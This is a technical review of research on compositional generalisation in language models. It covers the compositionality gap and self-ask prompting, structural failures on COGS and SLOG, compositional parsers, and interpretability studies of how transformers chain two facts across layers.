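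The measured gap may also depend on how reliably a model recalls individual facts. According to *Composition Collapse*, a model that answers a sub-question correctly once may still fail to produce the same fact within a chain. For example, it might give Mexico's calling code correctly once but get it wrong when the question is worded differently. The standard measure would count this as a known fact and attribute any later error to composition, so the gap it reports mixes unreliable recall with failures to combine facts. The paper instead counts a wrong answer as a failure of composition only if the model has passed two checks, one on the individual facts and one on sub-questions matched to the original question.

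Press and colleagues tested models from 2022 and earlier. In newer families, the gap does shrink with size. Khandelwal and Pavlick found that it fell from 72% in the smallest Llama 3 model to 39% in the largest, on tasks that included arithmetic and translation as well as facts.

### Self-ask prompting

In these tests the model has to answer immediately, so any combining of facts has to happen inside the network, which researchers call latent reasoning. With chain of thought, the model instead writes out intermediate steps before its answer. Press and colleagues found that chain of thought narrows the gap, and proposed a more structured version called self-ask.

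An October 2022 blog post by the researchers, *Self-ask Prompting*, sets out the method. The prompt begins with four worked examples, and the new question follows them. One example concerns the date of birth of the founder of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, and proceeds as follows:

1. After the question comes a line stating that follow-up questions are needed.
2. The first follow-up question is who founded Craigslist.
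3. A line labelled as an intermediate answer names Craig Newmark.
4. The second follow-up question is when Craig Newmark was born.
5. A second intermediate answer gives 6 December 1952.
6. A fixed phrase introduces the final answer, which repeats that date.

A language model tends to continue the pattern of a text, so it writes the same kinds of lines for the new question. The fourth step makes the difference because the bridge entity's name is by then in the text, and the model only has to answer a single-hop question about Craig Newmark. It no longer has to hold an unstated name in its internal representations while looking up a second fact.

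The fixed labels also let a program pick out each follow-up question, send it to Google and insert the result as the intermediate answer, after which the model continues. An ordinary chain of thought is continuous prose, so it is harder to tell where one sub-question ends and the next begins.

The Decoder's *New prompt method lets GPT-3 answer questions better* gives the example of asking who was US president when superconductivity was discovered. GPT-3 answered incorrectly both directly and with chain of thought, but correctly with self-ask. The article also reports that self-ask narrowed the compositionality gap and, for some of the models tested, closed it. The gap therefore depends on how a model is prompted as well as on the model itself, and a model that has a gap when it must answer at once may have none when it can write out the steps.

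### Bamboogle

The questions in Compositional Celebrities follow a few fixed patterns. For a more varied test, Press and colleagues wrote Bamboogle, a set of 125 questions that Google could not answer when they tried it, such as "What is the maximum airspeed (in km/h) of the third fastest bird?" A system that combines a model with Google therefore has to break each question up before searching can help.

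Press and colleagues report that self-ask improves on chain of thought and that adding a search engine further improves accuracy. *Multi-Step Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey* (2024) reports that self-ask outperforms chain of thought by a few percentage points on three multi-hop benchmarks. Other groups have run some of these methods on Bamboogle. Their results below are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one.

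| Method | Model | Who ran the test | F1 on Bamboogle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | text-davinci-002 | Wang and colleagues | 20.6 |
| Chain of thought | text-davinci-002 | Wang and colleagues | 45.2 |
| Self-ask with Google search | code-davinci-002 | Yoran and colleagues | 64.6 |

Both models are from 2022 and belong to the GPT-3 generation. The first two scores come from *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Wang, Min and colleagues, 2022) and are directly comparable because the model and questions were the same. Writing out the steps more than doubled the score. The third score comes from *Answering Questions by Meta-Reasoning over Multiple Chains of Thought* (Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues, 2023), which used a different model and different worked examples, so the table does not show how much of the further increase is due to self-ask or to searching. On another multi-hop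 benchmark, that paper's version of self-ask with search scored 63.8, while the paper lists the original version, which ran on text-davinci-002, at 52.6.

Comparisons between papers are difficult for two more reasons. *Semi-Structured Chain-of-Thought* (Su, Le and colleagues, 2023) notes that Bamboogle has no official scoring method, and borrows one from another benchmark. Bamboogle also has only 125 questions, so each question is worth 0.8 percentage points, and a system that gets half of them right has a standard error of about 4.5 points. An advantage of a few points on Bamboogle alone could therefore be due to chance, but the difference between direct answers and chain of thought is too large for chance to explain.

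Wang and colleagues also found that the model's chain-of-thought steps contained only 45.2% of the bridge entities that the questions required. A model that never identifies the third fastest bird is unlikely to find its speed, so many of the remaining errors probably came from missing facts rather than failures to combine known ones. Such errors lower accuracy on Bamboogle but do not count towards the compositionality gap. A search engine could be expected to fix them, although Jacovi, Caciularu and colleagues (2023), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Tool-Assisted Generation Strategies*, found no general benefit from tools on four other datasets.

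A second experiment suggests that the model could already chain facts in writing, and that the worked examples mainly prompted it to do so rather than teaching it how. Wang and colleagues rewrote the examples so that their reasoning was invalid. To find the grandchild of Dambar Shah, one altered example identified his kingdom and then named a child of the kingdom's founder. The model's score fell only from 45.2 to 39.4, still far above the 20.6 for direct answers, and when its final answer was correct, its own steps were nearly always sound.

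### How the gap compares with COGS

COGS and Compositional Celebrities differ in what they treat as a primitive (the smallest known part in such tests) and in how they establish that a combination is new.

| | COGS | Compositional Celebrities |
|---|---|---|
| Primitive | A word | A single fact |
| New combination | A word or phrase in a grammatical position where training never placed it | Two facts that probably never occurred together in training |
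| Evidence that the combination is new | The designers generated all the training data | The facts have little to do with each other |
| Evidence that the model knows the parts | They occur in training, and the model does well on the in-distribution test | The model answers each sub-question correctly |
| Required output | A complete logical form | A short answer |

COGS and Compositional Celebrities have different primitives. "Frida Kahlo was born in Mexico" is a single unit in Compositional Celebrities, but by the standards of COGS, interpreting that sentence would itself require composing its parts.

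The two tests also correspond to different definitions of success. *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* (2025) discusses a definition from a survey of researchers by McCurdy and colleagues, who call a model's behaviour compositional if it tends to handle a whole correctly when it handles the parts correctly. The compositionality gap measures how often a model falls short of this. The 2025 paper objects that the definition cannot settle whether a model is systematic in Fodor and Pylyshyn's sense, because it leaves out the training data. For example, a model trained on every answer in Compositional Celebrities would have no gap. COGS rules out that possibility, but it does not check that the model can interpret the parts of each sentence.

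A model can fail either COGS or a test of two-hop questions without having the weakness that the other is meant to detect. A COGS model might fail because its training data does not determine the intended answer. *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* (2025) argues that in one hard COGS task, the training data leaves the target ambiguous or even contradicts it. Two-hop questions do not have this problem. If Kahlo was born in Mexico and Mexico's calling code is 52, then the calling code of her country of birth can only be 52, so ambiguity cannot explain an error by a model that knows both facts.

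Conversely, a model with a large compositionality gap may have no trouble with sentence structure. Self-ask provides some evidence of this. To ask "Who was the founder of Craigslist?" and then ask when that person was born, a model has to work out which part of the original question depends on the other. If it breaks the question down correctly and reaches the right answer, but gets the same question wrong when it has to answer immediately, it probably understood the question but failed to use the first fact to retrieve the second.

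## The case that the architecture is at fault: evidence from semantic parsing

Kim and Linzen concluded from COGS that neural networks need a stronger built-in bias towards structure. In full training sentences, a modified noun is always an object, as in "Noah ate the cake on the plate". A learner could infer that a noun phrase followed by a prepositional phrase makes a larger noun phrase, which can go wherever noun phrases go. It could also infer that a prepositional phrase may follow an object. Both rules fit every training sentence, but only the first covers "The cake on the table burned". A learner that builds trees, in which phrases contain other phrases, favours the first rule from the start because it treats a modified noun phrase like any other noun phrase. A learner that handles only strings of tokens has no such preference.

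In *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers*, Weißenhorn, Yao and colleagues (2022) describe the lexical cases as filling in fixed templates. To interpret "hedgehog" as an object, a model can reuse a familiar logical form and change a word. On this view, high scores on the lexical cases don't show that a model can interpret an unlimited number of new structures, as people can. Only the structural cases test for that ability.

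### What Yao and Koller tested

*Structural generalization is hard for sequence-to-sequence models* (Yao and Koller, 2022) looks for this weakness in models that map one sequence of tokens to another. An encoder turns the input into internal representations, and a decoder then generates the output one token at a time, using those representations and the tokens it has already generated. Kim and Linzen's networks were of this kind, as are T5 and BART, the two pretrained transformers that Yao and Koller trained on COGS.

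Both models scored above 90% on the lexical cases and 0% on the subject-modifier test. Of six other sequence-to-sequence models in Yao and Koller's comparison, five also scored 0% on that test. The sixth scored 100% on everything, but its designers had used a grammar to generate extra training sentences with deeper nesting. It could not handle nesting deeper than in those sentences. Sentence length does not explain the zeros, because the subject-modifier sentences are no longer than the training sentences.

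The failures could still come from something specific to representing meaning, or from the notation COGS uses to do it. Yao and Koller therefore kept the same sentences but changed what the model had to produce. In one version of the task it produces a syntax tree, and in another a list of parts of speech, such as noun or verb. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Output | Model | Subject-modifier test | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | Lexical cases |
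|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical form | BART | 0 | 0 | 12 | 91 |
| Logical form | T5 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 97 |
| Syntax tree | BART | 0 | 9 | 22 | 99 |
| Syntax tree | T5 | 5 | 7 | 9 | 99 |
| Syntax tree | Neural Berkeley Parser, which builds trees by design | 84 | 95 | 98 | 100 |
| Parts of speech | BART | 0 | 6 | 19 | 98 |
| Parts of speech | T5 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 98 |
| Parts of speech | Lookup table with each word's most frequent label | 92 | 98 | 100 | 92 |

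In training sentences, a verb normally comes soon after the subject noun. Given "The baby on a tray in the house screamed", T5 put a verb straight after "baby" in all three tasks. Its logical form has the baby screaming a tray, with "scream" numbered as word 2, which is "on" (counting from zero). Its syntax tree labels "on" as a verb. Its list of parts of speech has a verb in the same place, and has 11 labels for nine words. Yao and Koller suggest that T5 reuses the output pattern for sentences with a modified object, even though "scream" takes no object here.

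The part-of-speech results also narrow the claim. Labelling words requires no tree, and a simple lookup table does it almost perfectly. The table always produces one label per word, while T5 can output any sequence. On this task, T5 lacks a firm link between each word and its label, which is a much weaker constraint than a bias towards trees.

### Encoder or decoder

To locate the fault, Yao and Koller trained probes, small classifiers that predict a property from a network's internal representations. Their probes predicted phrase structure or who did what to whom from the output of BART's encoder. When the probes' training data included 60% of the generalisation set, they got 80 to 92% of the sentences right on each structural case. With random vectors in place of BART's representations, they got at most 65% right, and usually close to 0%. Yao and Koller concluded that the encoder captures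 the structure but that the decoder cannot use it to generalise.

Another result makes this diagnosis less certain. Probes trained only on the original training data also scored 0% on modified subjects, even though they label words and phrases rather than generate a sequence. BART's encoder may represent modified subjects and modified objects so differently that learning to label one does not help a probe label the other. If so, the encoder is also partly at fault.

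BART still scored 0% on the subject-modifier test when Yao and Koller gave it the correct syntax tree as input in both training and testing.

The models did much better when they only had to copy a phrase from the sentence. Asked what burned in "The cake on the plate burned", BART and T5 picked out the right phrase 99% and 100% of the time, respectively. But they could do this with a simple rule, such as taking everything to the left of the verb. Yao and Koller also wrote questions that the models could not answer with such a rule. In "Oliver said that Noah discovers a boy and slept", only the tense shows that Oliver slept. After training on three of the four combinations of tenses, BART scored 37% on the fourth and T5 16%.

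Moisio and colleagues think it is premature to blame the transformer without evidence of either the same failure across several datasets and types of task or a defect in the network's inner workings. Yao and Koller varied the task, but nearly all their data comes from COGS sentences, so their tasks share the same gap in the training data. They also cite a 2020 experiment outside COGS, in which sequence-to-sequence models struggled to turn statements into questions and tree-based models did better.

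### How a compositional parser works

Weißenhorn, Donatelli and Koller (2022), in *Compositional generalization with a broad-coverage semantic parser*, adapted AM-Parser to COGS. It had already achieved high accuracy on several collections of ordinary text, so it was not a tool made for the benchmark. It treats a logical form as a graph, with a node for each thing or event, and builds the graph in three steps. For "The cake on the table burned", leaving out the articles, they are:

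1. A neural tagger gives each word a fragment of the graph. "Cake" and "table" each get a single node. "Burned" gets a node with an empty slot for its theme, and "on" gets a node with slots for the two nouns it relates.
2. A neural parser links the words in a tree. "Cake" hangs from "burned", "on" from "cake", and "table" from "on".
3. A fixed procedure assembles the graph. An operation called Apply puts "table" into a slot of "on". Another, called Modify, attaches the result to "cake". Apply then puts "cake" into the theme slot of "burned".

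Only the first two steps involve learning. After Modify, "cake" is still the root of its part of the graph, and Apply connects the verb to that root. This design builds in the principle of compositionality, because Apply is the same operation whether or not "cake" has a modifier, and whether the phrase is a subject or an object.

The best version scored 98.4% on COGS, but that figure depends on three additions: BERT, a pretrained transformer that supplies the word representations; a measure of the distance between words; and the training set with 100 exposure examples per word. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

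| Version of AM-Parser | Training set | Subject-modifier test | Nested clauses | Nested prepositional phrases | Lexical cases | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Standard | 38 | 100 | 61 | 59 | 60 |
| With distance | Standard | 26 | 100 | 98 | 61 | 63 |
| With BERT | Standard | 59 | 100 | 36 | 82 | 80 |
| With BERT and distance | Standard | 72 | 100 | 97 | 76 | 78 |
| With BERT and distance | 100 exposures | 78 | 100 | 99 | 99 | 98 |

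Nested clauses are easy for every version of the parser because a verb like "said" has exactly one slot for a clause. A noun can take any number of modifiers, so the parser has to attach each phrase to the right noun. The distance measure helps because a prepositional phrase in COGS always modifies the noun just before it, which is not true of English in general. The extra exposure examples fixed a lexical weakness, since the parser often produced the right structure but the wrong word, such as "kennel" for "hedgehog".

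The subject-modifier scores range from 26 to 78%. The fixed procedure turns a correct tree into a correct meaning, but the neural parser must first find that tree, and it often fails when the arrangement is unfamiliar. Even so, the basic version scored 38% without pretraining, on a test where sequence-to-sequence models trained without grammar-generated data scored zero.

### Better training and a hand-written transformer

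Some of the original failures had little to do with architecture. In *The Devil is in the Detail*, Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021) switched off early stopping, which ends training once results on familiar kinds of example stop improving. In Kim and Linzen's code, this raised the transformer's score from 35% to 65%. With other changes to the set-up, their best model reached 81%. One of these changes was to shrink the positional encodings relative to the word representations, which gave an average of 80%, against 62% with no scaling.

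They also tried relative positional encodings, which mark how far apart tokens are instead of each token's position in the sequence. When models trained on SCAN commands that needed up to 26 actions were tested on commands that needed more, these encodings raised accuracy from 29% to 61%. In a transformer that reuses its weights in every layer, accuracy rose from 21% to 100%.

In-distribution accuracy on COGS was about 100% with or without these changes, so it did not show which settings would generalise. Csordás and colleagues had to use the generalisation set itself to choose them, and they acknowledge the risk of fitting a model to the test set. More importantly for the architecture view, better training removed most of the lexical failures but left all three structural scores at zero.

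Transformers can express a solution to COGS, so an inability to express the right rule does not explain their failures on it. A program in RASP shows this. RASP is a language whose operations match those of a transformer, so a RASP program amounts to a transformer with hand-chosen weights. Yao and Koller cite a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn that transformers cannot learn to recognise correctly nested brackets, but that proof concerns inputs of unlimited length, while COGS stops at 12 levels of nesting.

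The program looks for 19 flat patterns, such as noun-verb-noun. When it identifies who did what, it skips any noun in a prepositional phrase. In "The cake on the table burned", it skips "table", which leaves the familiar pattern "The cake burned". It scores 100% on the subject-modifier test, 99.9% on nested clauses and 98.4% on nested prepositional phrases. It does this without ever building a tree, so COGS does not require one.

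Transformers trained in the ordinary way make errors as if they lacked the rule about skipping nouns. For sentences with one verb and a modified agent before it, 765 of the model's logical forms contained a single mistake about the agent. In 740 of these, the model had chosen the noun nearest the verb.

The hand-written program shows that transformers can represent the solution, but they may still be unlikely to learn it, which is what a missing bias would mean. A person who knew the task wrote the program's rules, and the program is given each word's part of speech.

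### A parser that learns its own rules

Wei's April 2026 parser works with explicit grammatical structure but has to learn how to combine it. A fixed BERT model encodes the sentence, and the parser reduces each content word to one of 32 codes. A small network then updates every position up to 60 times, applying the same update everywhere, based only on the position's immediate neighbours. The parser then reads a grammatical type off each position. Wei trained the parser with types taken from correct parses.

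The types come from combinatory categorial grammar, in which a word's type specifies what it combines with and on which side. To make a sentence, "slept" combines with a noun phrase on its left, while "ate" combines first with one on its right and then with one on its left.

In a single run on COGS, this parser scored 100% on all 18 lexical cases and both kinds of nesting, but 0% on the subject-modifier test. On SLOG's version of that test, it scored 0% in all ten runs, while scoring 100% on modified indirect objects. Wei attributes the failure to the training data, where modified noun phrases always join a verb on their left. A modified subject has to join a verb on its right, and the parser has seen modified noun phrases and subjects in training but never a modified subject.

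This result is evidence against the decoder being the cause, because the parser does not write its output token by token. The parser also handles 12 levels of nesting, so it does not lack structure in general. A very different kind of network fails where the transformers do, which suggests that the gap in the training data matters whatever the architecture. But the boundary between what the parser can and cannot do is not quite as clear as Wei describes. The parser correctly parsed 47 of SLOG's 1,000 sentences with a relative clause in the subject. Wei argues that the clause in these does not modify the main subject, but in the example given, "The girl that the duck broke hoped that a cake was burned", "that the duck broke" modifies "the girl".

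In July 2026 Wei published a second parser, which has the same encoder and similar types but uses 37 hand-written rules instead of the learned updates. All three parsers in the table use BERT, and the last column gives their accuracy on SLOG subjects with a prepositional phrase.

| Parser | Types specify direction | Rules for combining | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| AM-Parser | No | Hand-written | 57.6% |
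| Wei, April 2026 | Yes | Learned | 0% |
| Wei, July 2026 | Yes | Hand-written | 92.8% |

Wei attributes the July parser's success to direction. The parser beat AM-Parser on all five SLOG cases in which a modifier or a gap moves to a new position, by an average of 29.9 points, and lost on all six cases about depth. AM-Parser cannot express one of the five constructions and scores 0% on it. Without that case, the average lead is about 13 points. The April parser also had directed types but scored 0% on modified subjects, so direction alone cannot explain the July parser's success. In the April paper, Wei credits AM-Parser's partial success on these sentences to operations that ignore direction.

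The hand-written rules are a more likely cause of the jump from 0% to 92.8%, although the two parsers differ in smaller ways. One rule combines a noun phrase and its modifier into a larger noun phrase, so the rule that joins a subject to its verb applies as usual. This is good evidence that built-in structure makes up for missing training examples, but it is no evidence that a network could learn the rule from the same data.

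Built-in rules do not prevent every failure. With BERT as its encoder, the July parser scored 18.8% on clauses nested three deep, while AM-Parser scored 100%. The July parser's results also varied widely from run to run. Replacing BERT with a stronger encoder, DeBERTa-v3-large, raised its score on these clauses to 81.9% and its overall SLOG score from 75.9% to 90.7%.

### Evidence from inside networks

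Kumon and Yanaka (2025), in *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization*, looked for the kind of internal defect that Moisio and colleagues have in mind. They trained small transformers from scratch to parse English or translate it into Japanese, using training data in which modified nouns appeared only as direct objects. They then searched each trained network for a subnetwork that, with the rest switched off, generalises better than the whole network.

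In parsing, the whole network scored 55.3% on modified indirect objects and the subnetwork scored 91.2%. On modified subjects the scores were 0.1% and 12.4%, and in translation they were 0% and 57.0%. A network can therefore contain a subnetwork that generalises better than the whole. However, the search for the subnetwork used part of the generalisation set, and choosing connections using correct answers may itself create some of the ability to generalise.

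Kumon and Yanaka next removed information about grammar from the internal representations. Without information about phrases, the subnetworks' accuracy fell to almost zero. When they removed only the information about modified indirect objects, the indirect-object subnetwork kept much of its accuracy, although a compositional solution should depend on that information. They concluded that the subnetwork's method is partly non-compositional. On the translation task, the networks learned the non-compositional part within the first 200 of 500 passes through the data, while the part that relied on syntax continued to improve.

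Removing information about modified direct objects considerably raised accuracy on modified subjects, especially in parsing. The network seems to have associated modification with the object position, as T5's errors also suggest.

Kumon and Yanaka argue that transformers need a better built-in bias, but one of their experiments suggests that the training data contributes to the failures. When they added training sentences with relative clauses attached to direct and indirect objects, the whole network's accuracy on indirect objects with prepositional phrases rose by about 40 points, with no change to the architecture.

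McCoy and colleagues ask how networks can have compositional representations, as their own results indicate, and still generalise so poorly. In one experiment, they fitted their symbolic approximation to a network without using any sentences that had "scientist" as the subject. The approximation still worked for such sentences, so the network must encode words and their roles systematically. But the network could learn from these sentences during its own training, because the researchers withheld them only when fitting the approximation.

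McCoy and colleagues conjecture that networks may develop compositional representations only for combinations they have encountered. They illustrate this with word2vec, an early model that stores one vector, or list of numbers, for each word. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting "man" and adding "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen". If "queen" had been missing from the training text, its vector would never have taken on the right values, however regular the others were. They leave open whether this applies to networks more complex than a lookup table. Yao and Koller's probes may count against the conjecture. BART's pretraining data almost certainly included modified subjects, yet a classifier trained on modified objects could not read the structure of modified subjects from BART's representations.

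## The case that the architecture is at fault: how transformers chain two facts

Researchers who blame the architecture point to a missing preference for tree structure on COGS, but on multi-hop questions they point to the order in which a transformer's layers run. Each layer runs once, from first to last, and normally has its own weights. To answer a two-hop question without writing out intermediate steps, the model has to find the first fact early enough for the remaining layers to find the second.

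### The path of a question through the layers

One example comes from Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* The prompt is "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder, and the right continuation is "Lula". In models like GPT and LLaMA, each position receives information only from itself and earlier positions. The model therefore cannot identify the singer at the word "singer", because the song title comes later. The earliest it can do so is at the end of "Superstition". Experiments on several models suggest three stages:

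1. In the early layers, the representation at the end of "Superstition" comes to encode Stevie Wonder.
2. In the middle layers, attention carries this information to the last word, "is", where the model has to produce its answer.
3. In later layers, the representation at "is" comes to encode Lula.

The third stage requires the later layers to hold the fact that Wonder's mother is Lula. Suppose a model stores that fact only in layer 5 and does not identify Wonder until layer 9. It can complete "The mother of Stevie Wonder is" correctly, because the name enters at the first layer and reaches layer 5 in time. In the two-hop question, the model identifies Wonder after layer 5 has finished, and the computation does not return to earlier layers. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) notes that nothing guarantees that a fact is stored in a layer where it is needed.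 Self-ask prompting avoids the problem, because a name that the model has written down passes through every layer from the first.

### Evidence for each hop

Yang and colleagues looked for the two hops separately in three LLaMA 2 models, using 45,595 two-hop prompts of 52 types. For the first hop, they took the representation at the end of "Superstition" and converted it into word probabilities, as if it came from the model's last layer. They checked whether "Stevie" was more probable than in a prompt about a different singer, such as the singer of "Thriller", or a different relation, such as "a plagiarist of 'Superstition'".

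For the second hop, they calculated the effect of changing the representation very slightly in the direction that makes "Stevie" more probable. If the model uses the bridge entity, its predictions should move closer to those it makes for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". A model that doesn't perform the hop being tested would pass either test about half the time. Each percentage below is from the layer with the highest pass rate.

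| | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion | 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| First hop, compared with a different song | 71% | 72% | 78% |
| First hop, compared with a different relation | 63% | 64% | 76% |
| Second hop | 64% | 65% | 61% |
| Prompt types above 80%, first hop (different song) | 18 of 52 | 25 of 52 | 34 of 52 |
| Prompt types above 80%, second hop | 10 of 52 | 7 of 52 | 5 of 52 |

Evidence for the first hop grows with model size, but evidence for the second does not. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be why Press and colleagues found that the compositionality gap did not narrow in larger GPT-3 models. Results differ greatly between types of prompt, which the averages do not show. When the prompt asked for the president of the country with a given national anthem, all three models passed the first-hop test in at least 92% of cases and the second-hop test in at least 82%.

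These percentages measure how often a probability moved in the expected direction, not accuracy, and a model can pass the second-hop test without answering correctly. The smallest model's first-hop figure of 71% also comes from the last of its 32 layers, whose output no later position can use, so recall there is too late to help. On the other hand, the method follows one route through one layer at a time, and Yang and colleagues note that it may miss reasoning spread over several. They leave open whether the flat second-hop result reflects the architecture or the pretraining, since all three models have much the same design and training.

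### Back-patching

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, examined questions that models get wrong despite answering correctly about each fact separately, the failures that the compositionality gap measures. Their questions resemble "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They discarded a question if the model gave the right answer to "The spouse of the performer is" or "The spouse of Imagine is", since it might be guessing or relying on an association. Yang, Kassner and colleagues, in *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, apply a stricter filter that excludes questions whose first entity and answer may have appeared together in training.

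Biran and colleagues read the representations with Patchscopes, a method that uses text generated by the model itself to describe what a representation encodes. They copied the representation of "Imagine" from some layer and inserted it into a second prompt, in place of the final "x". That prompt contains short descriptions of Syria, Leonardo DiCaprio and Samsung, so the model tends to continue with a description of whatever "x" now stands for. If John Lennon's name appeared in the generated text, they counted the bridge entity as found at that layer.

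They then used back-patching to test whether the second lookup comes too late. They ran a question through the model, copied the representation at one position from a later layer, and ran the question again with the copy inserted at the same position in an earlier layer. In the second run, the early layers can use information that had not been computed when they first ran. The layer numbers in the table are averages over the questions for which Patchscopes found the entity.

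| Model (number of layers) | Bridge entity found, correct answers | Bridge entity found, wrong answers | Final answer found, correct answers | Failures repaired at "Imagine" | Failures repaired at "is" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B (32) | 8.9 | 9.1 | 16.2 | 41% | 42% |
| LLaMA 2 13B (40) | 7.7 | 7.4 | 16.9 | 32% | 36% |
| LLaMA 3 8B (32) | 8.9 | 11.9 | 13.5 | 39% | 47% |
| LLaMA 3 70B (80) | 27.1 | 29.2 | 30.7 | 57% | 58% |
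| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 5.4 | 4.9 | 14.1 | 66% | 56% |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 5.0 | 6.3 | 13.5 | 63% | 62% |

In every model, the bridge entity appears before the final answer, as the three-stage account predicts. The repairs show that many of these models contain what they need to answer correctly but fail because they use it in the wrong place or at the wrong time.

The repair rates are best cases, however, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers produced the right answer, and a 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. They acknowledge that back-patching is not a practical way to answer questions, because nobody knows in advance which pair will work. A repair may also succeed either because the early layers hold a fact that the later ones lack or because the model needed more layers to finish.

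Evidence that the first hop comes later in failed questions is weak. Biran and colleagues report this delay as a general pattern, but it exceeds one layer in only three of the six models. In two others the bridge entity appears slightly earlier when the model fails, and one of these, Pythia 6.9B, has the highest repair rate. Patchscopes recovered the right final answer in 33 to 65% of failed questions, so some models may compute the answer but fail to output it. Patchscopes may instead be completing an unfinished lookup itself, since it passes the representation through further layers.

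### Layer-Order Inversion

Every question in *Hopping Too Late* has two hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied Patchscopes to GPT-J-6B and Llama 3 8B on questions with up to four hops, and challenged the idea that models resolve the hops in order as the layers proceed. The compositionality gap, calculated from the paper's counts of right and wrong answers, rises from 41% on two-hop questions to 59% on four-hop questions for Llama 3, and from 56% to 81% for GPT-J.

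On four-hop questions that Llama 3 answered correctly, the final answer was first readable at the last word in layer 4.2 on average. The first bridge entity was not readable at the question's subject until layer 5.6. A model that worked through the hops strictly in order would have the first result before the last. Liu and colleagues call the reversed order layer-order inversion and report that it becomes more common as hops increase.

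They propose that the early layers recall many related facts at once, including facts about later hops, and that attention in deeper layers then picks out the answer. On this account, recall at the last word can favour an answer before the model has identified every bridge entity. A model that knows all the facts can still fail, even if none is stored in the wrong layer, because the multi-hop wording may trigger only weak recall of the later facts or the deeper layers may not amplify the right one enough.

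The challenge does not overturn the two-hop findings, because Liu and colleagues saw no inversion on two-hop questions. In Llama 3, the bridge entity appeared at layer 4.6 and the answer at layer 10.1. The evidence from longer questions is mixed. On four-hop questions, GPT-J's answer appears at the last word in layer 9.5 on average, after all three bridge entities have appeared at the subject, but this comparison uses only 42 questions.

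Liu and colleagues found that disrupting GPT-J's early representations at the last few words harmed its answers more than disrupting those at the subject. In Llama 3, which has the clearer inversion, disrupting the last few words had much less effect than disrupting the subject. An answer can evidently be readable early without much affecting the output.

Yang, Biran, Liu and their colleagues all studied existing models whose training data they did not control. Their results describe how those models process questions, but cannot show whether different training would have enabled the models to retrieve the second fact. Researchers can test that by training small transformers from scratch on invented facts.

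### Facts that never appeared in a combination

Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, trained an eight-layer transformer on facts about 2,000 invented entities. Each entity had 20 facts linking it to other entities, for a total of 40,000. The training data included every fact individually, as well as 273,600 two-hop combinations that used only 95% of the facts.

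The model fitted its training data after about 14,000 steps. Up to that point, its accuracy on new combinations of facts from the 95% had never exceeded 9.2%. Wang and colleagues kept training, and after roughly 50 times as many steps the model answered almost all of these combinations correctly, a late generalisation that researchers call grokking. But on combinations of facts from the withheld 5%, it still showed no sign of success after 2 million steps.

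Wang and colleagues found a two-stage circuit by altering representations and observing the effect on the answer. Layers up to the fifth look up the first fact, and the layers above it look up the second. They explain the circuit's slow emergence by how much the model has to store. A model that memorises everything stores 313,600 items: 40,000 facts and 273,600 combinations. A model with the circuit needs at most 80,000, because it stores each fact once in the lower layers and again in the upper layers only if the fact ever serves as a second hop. Training includes a penalty on large weights, which gradually favours the solution that stores less.

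This also explains the failure. If a fact never serves as a second hop in training, the model doesn't need a copy of it in the upper layers, because the lower copy is enough to answer questions about that fact alone. On the withheld combinations, the model still identified the bridge entity, but its upper layers didn't contain the second fact it needed to continue.

A second task supports this account. Wang and colleagues trained the same kind of model to compare two entities, for instance by age, and it succeeded even with withheld facts. Neither lookup depends on the other, so the model can retrieve both ages at the same time in the lower layers and compare them higher up. The difficulty therefore arises when the second lookup has to wait for the first, rather than whenever a transformer uses two facts.

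Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, confirmed that the second fact is the obstacle by separately withholding first and second facts from the combinations used in training. Their ordinary transformer learned to answer when only the first fact had been withheld, but stayed near chance whenever the second had. They then trained only the upper layers a little further on the withheld facts, giving these layers the model's internal representations of an entity and a relation instead of their names. Accuracy on the failed combinations rose substantially, even though this extra training included no two-hop questions.

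An ordinary transformer can therefore use these facts as second hops, but ordinary training on isolated facts does not teach its upper layers to do so. Experiments on exposure during training also support this result. The architecture contributes to the failure because it requires the model to learn the same fact twice.

### Sharing weights across layers

If separate weights cause the problem, running the same layers more than once should reduce it. The model could identify the bridge entity on the first pass and use the same stored facts on the second. Wang and colleagues tried this by giving the upper four layers of their transformer the same weights as the lower four. The model began to answer combinations of withheld facts, though it learned these much more slowly than the other combinations.

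Kohli and colleagues made a more direct comparison, using a dataset of the same size and design. A four-layer transformer that ran its layers twice learned to combine the withheld facts. An ordinary eight-layer transformer, which did the same amount of computation and had twice as many layers of weights, never scored above zero. Because both models had the same data, this is the strongest evidence here that the architecture itself matters. Running the layers more times also sped up learning. The model needed about 7,000 passes through the training data when it ran its layers twice, and about 2,000 when it ran them four times.

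The benefit also appears with questions in ordinary English. Zhang and colleagues trained models with shared weights on English questions built from the Wikidata5M collection of facts. When neither fact had appeared in a combination during training, a GPT-style model scored 66% and a Llama-style one 62%, compared with 84% and 54% on artificial symbols.

Reusing layers is not always enough. *DiscoLoop* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) sets a harder test with two separate groups of 500 entities. The model was trained on individual facts about both groups but on combinations of facts from only one. With two passes through the same layers, it correctly answered 71.1% of new combinations from that group and 8.3% from the other.

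Yet the first pass had identified the bridge entity almost perfectly in both groups. The remaining problem was how the model represented it. The shared layers had learned most of their facts from names in the input, but the bridge entity's representation after the first pass had a similarity of only about 0.3 to the representation of its name, on a scale with a maximum of 1.

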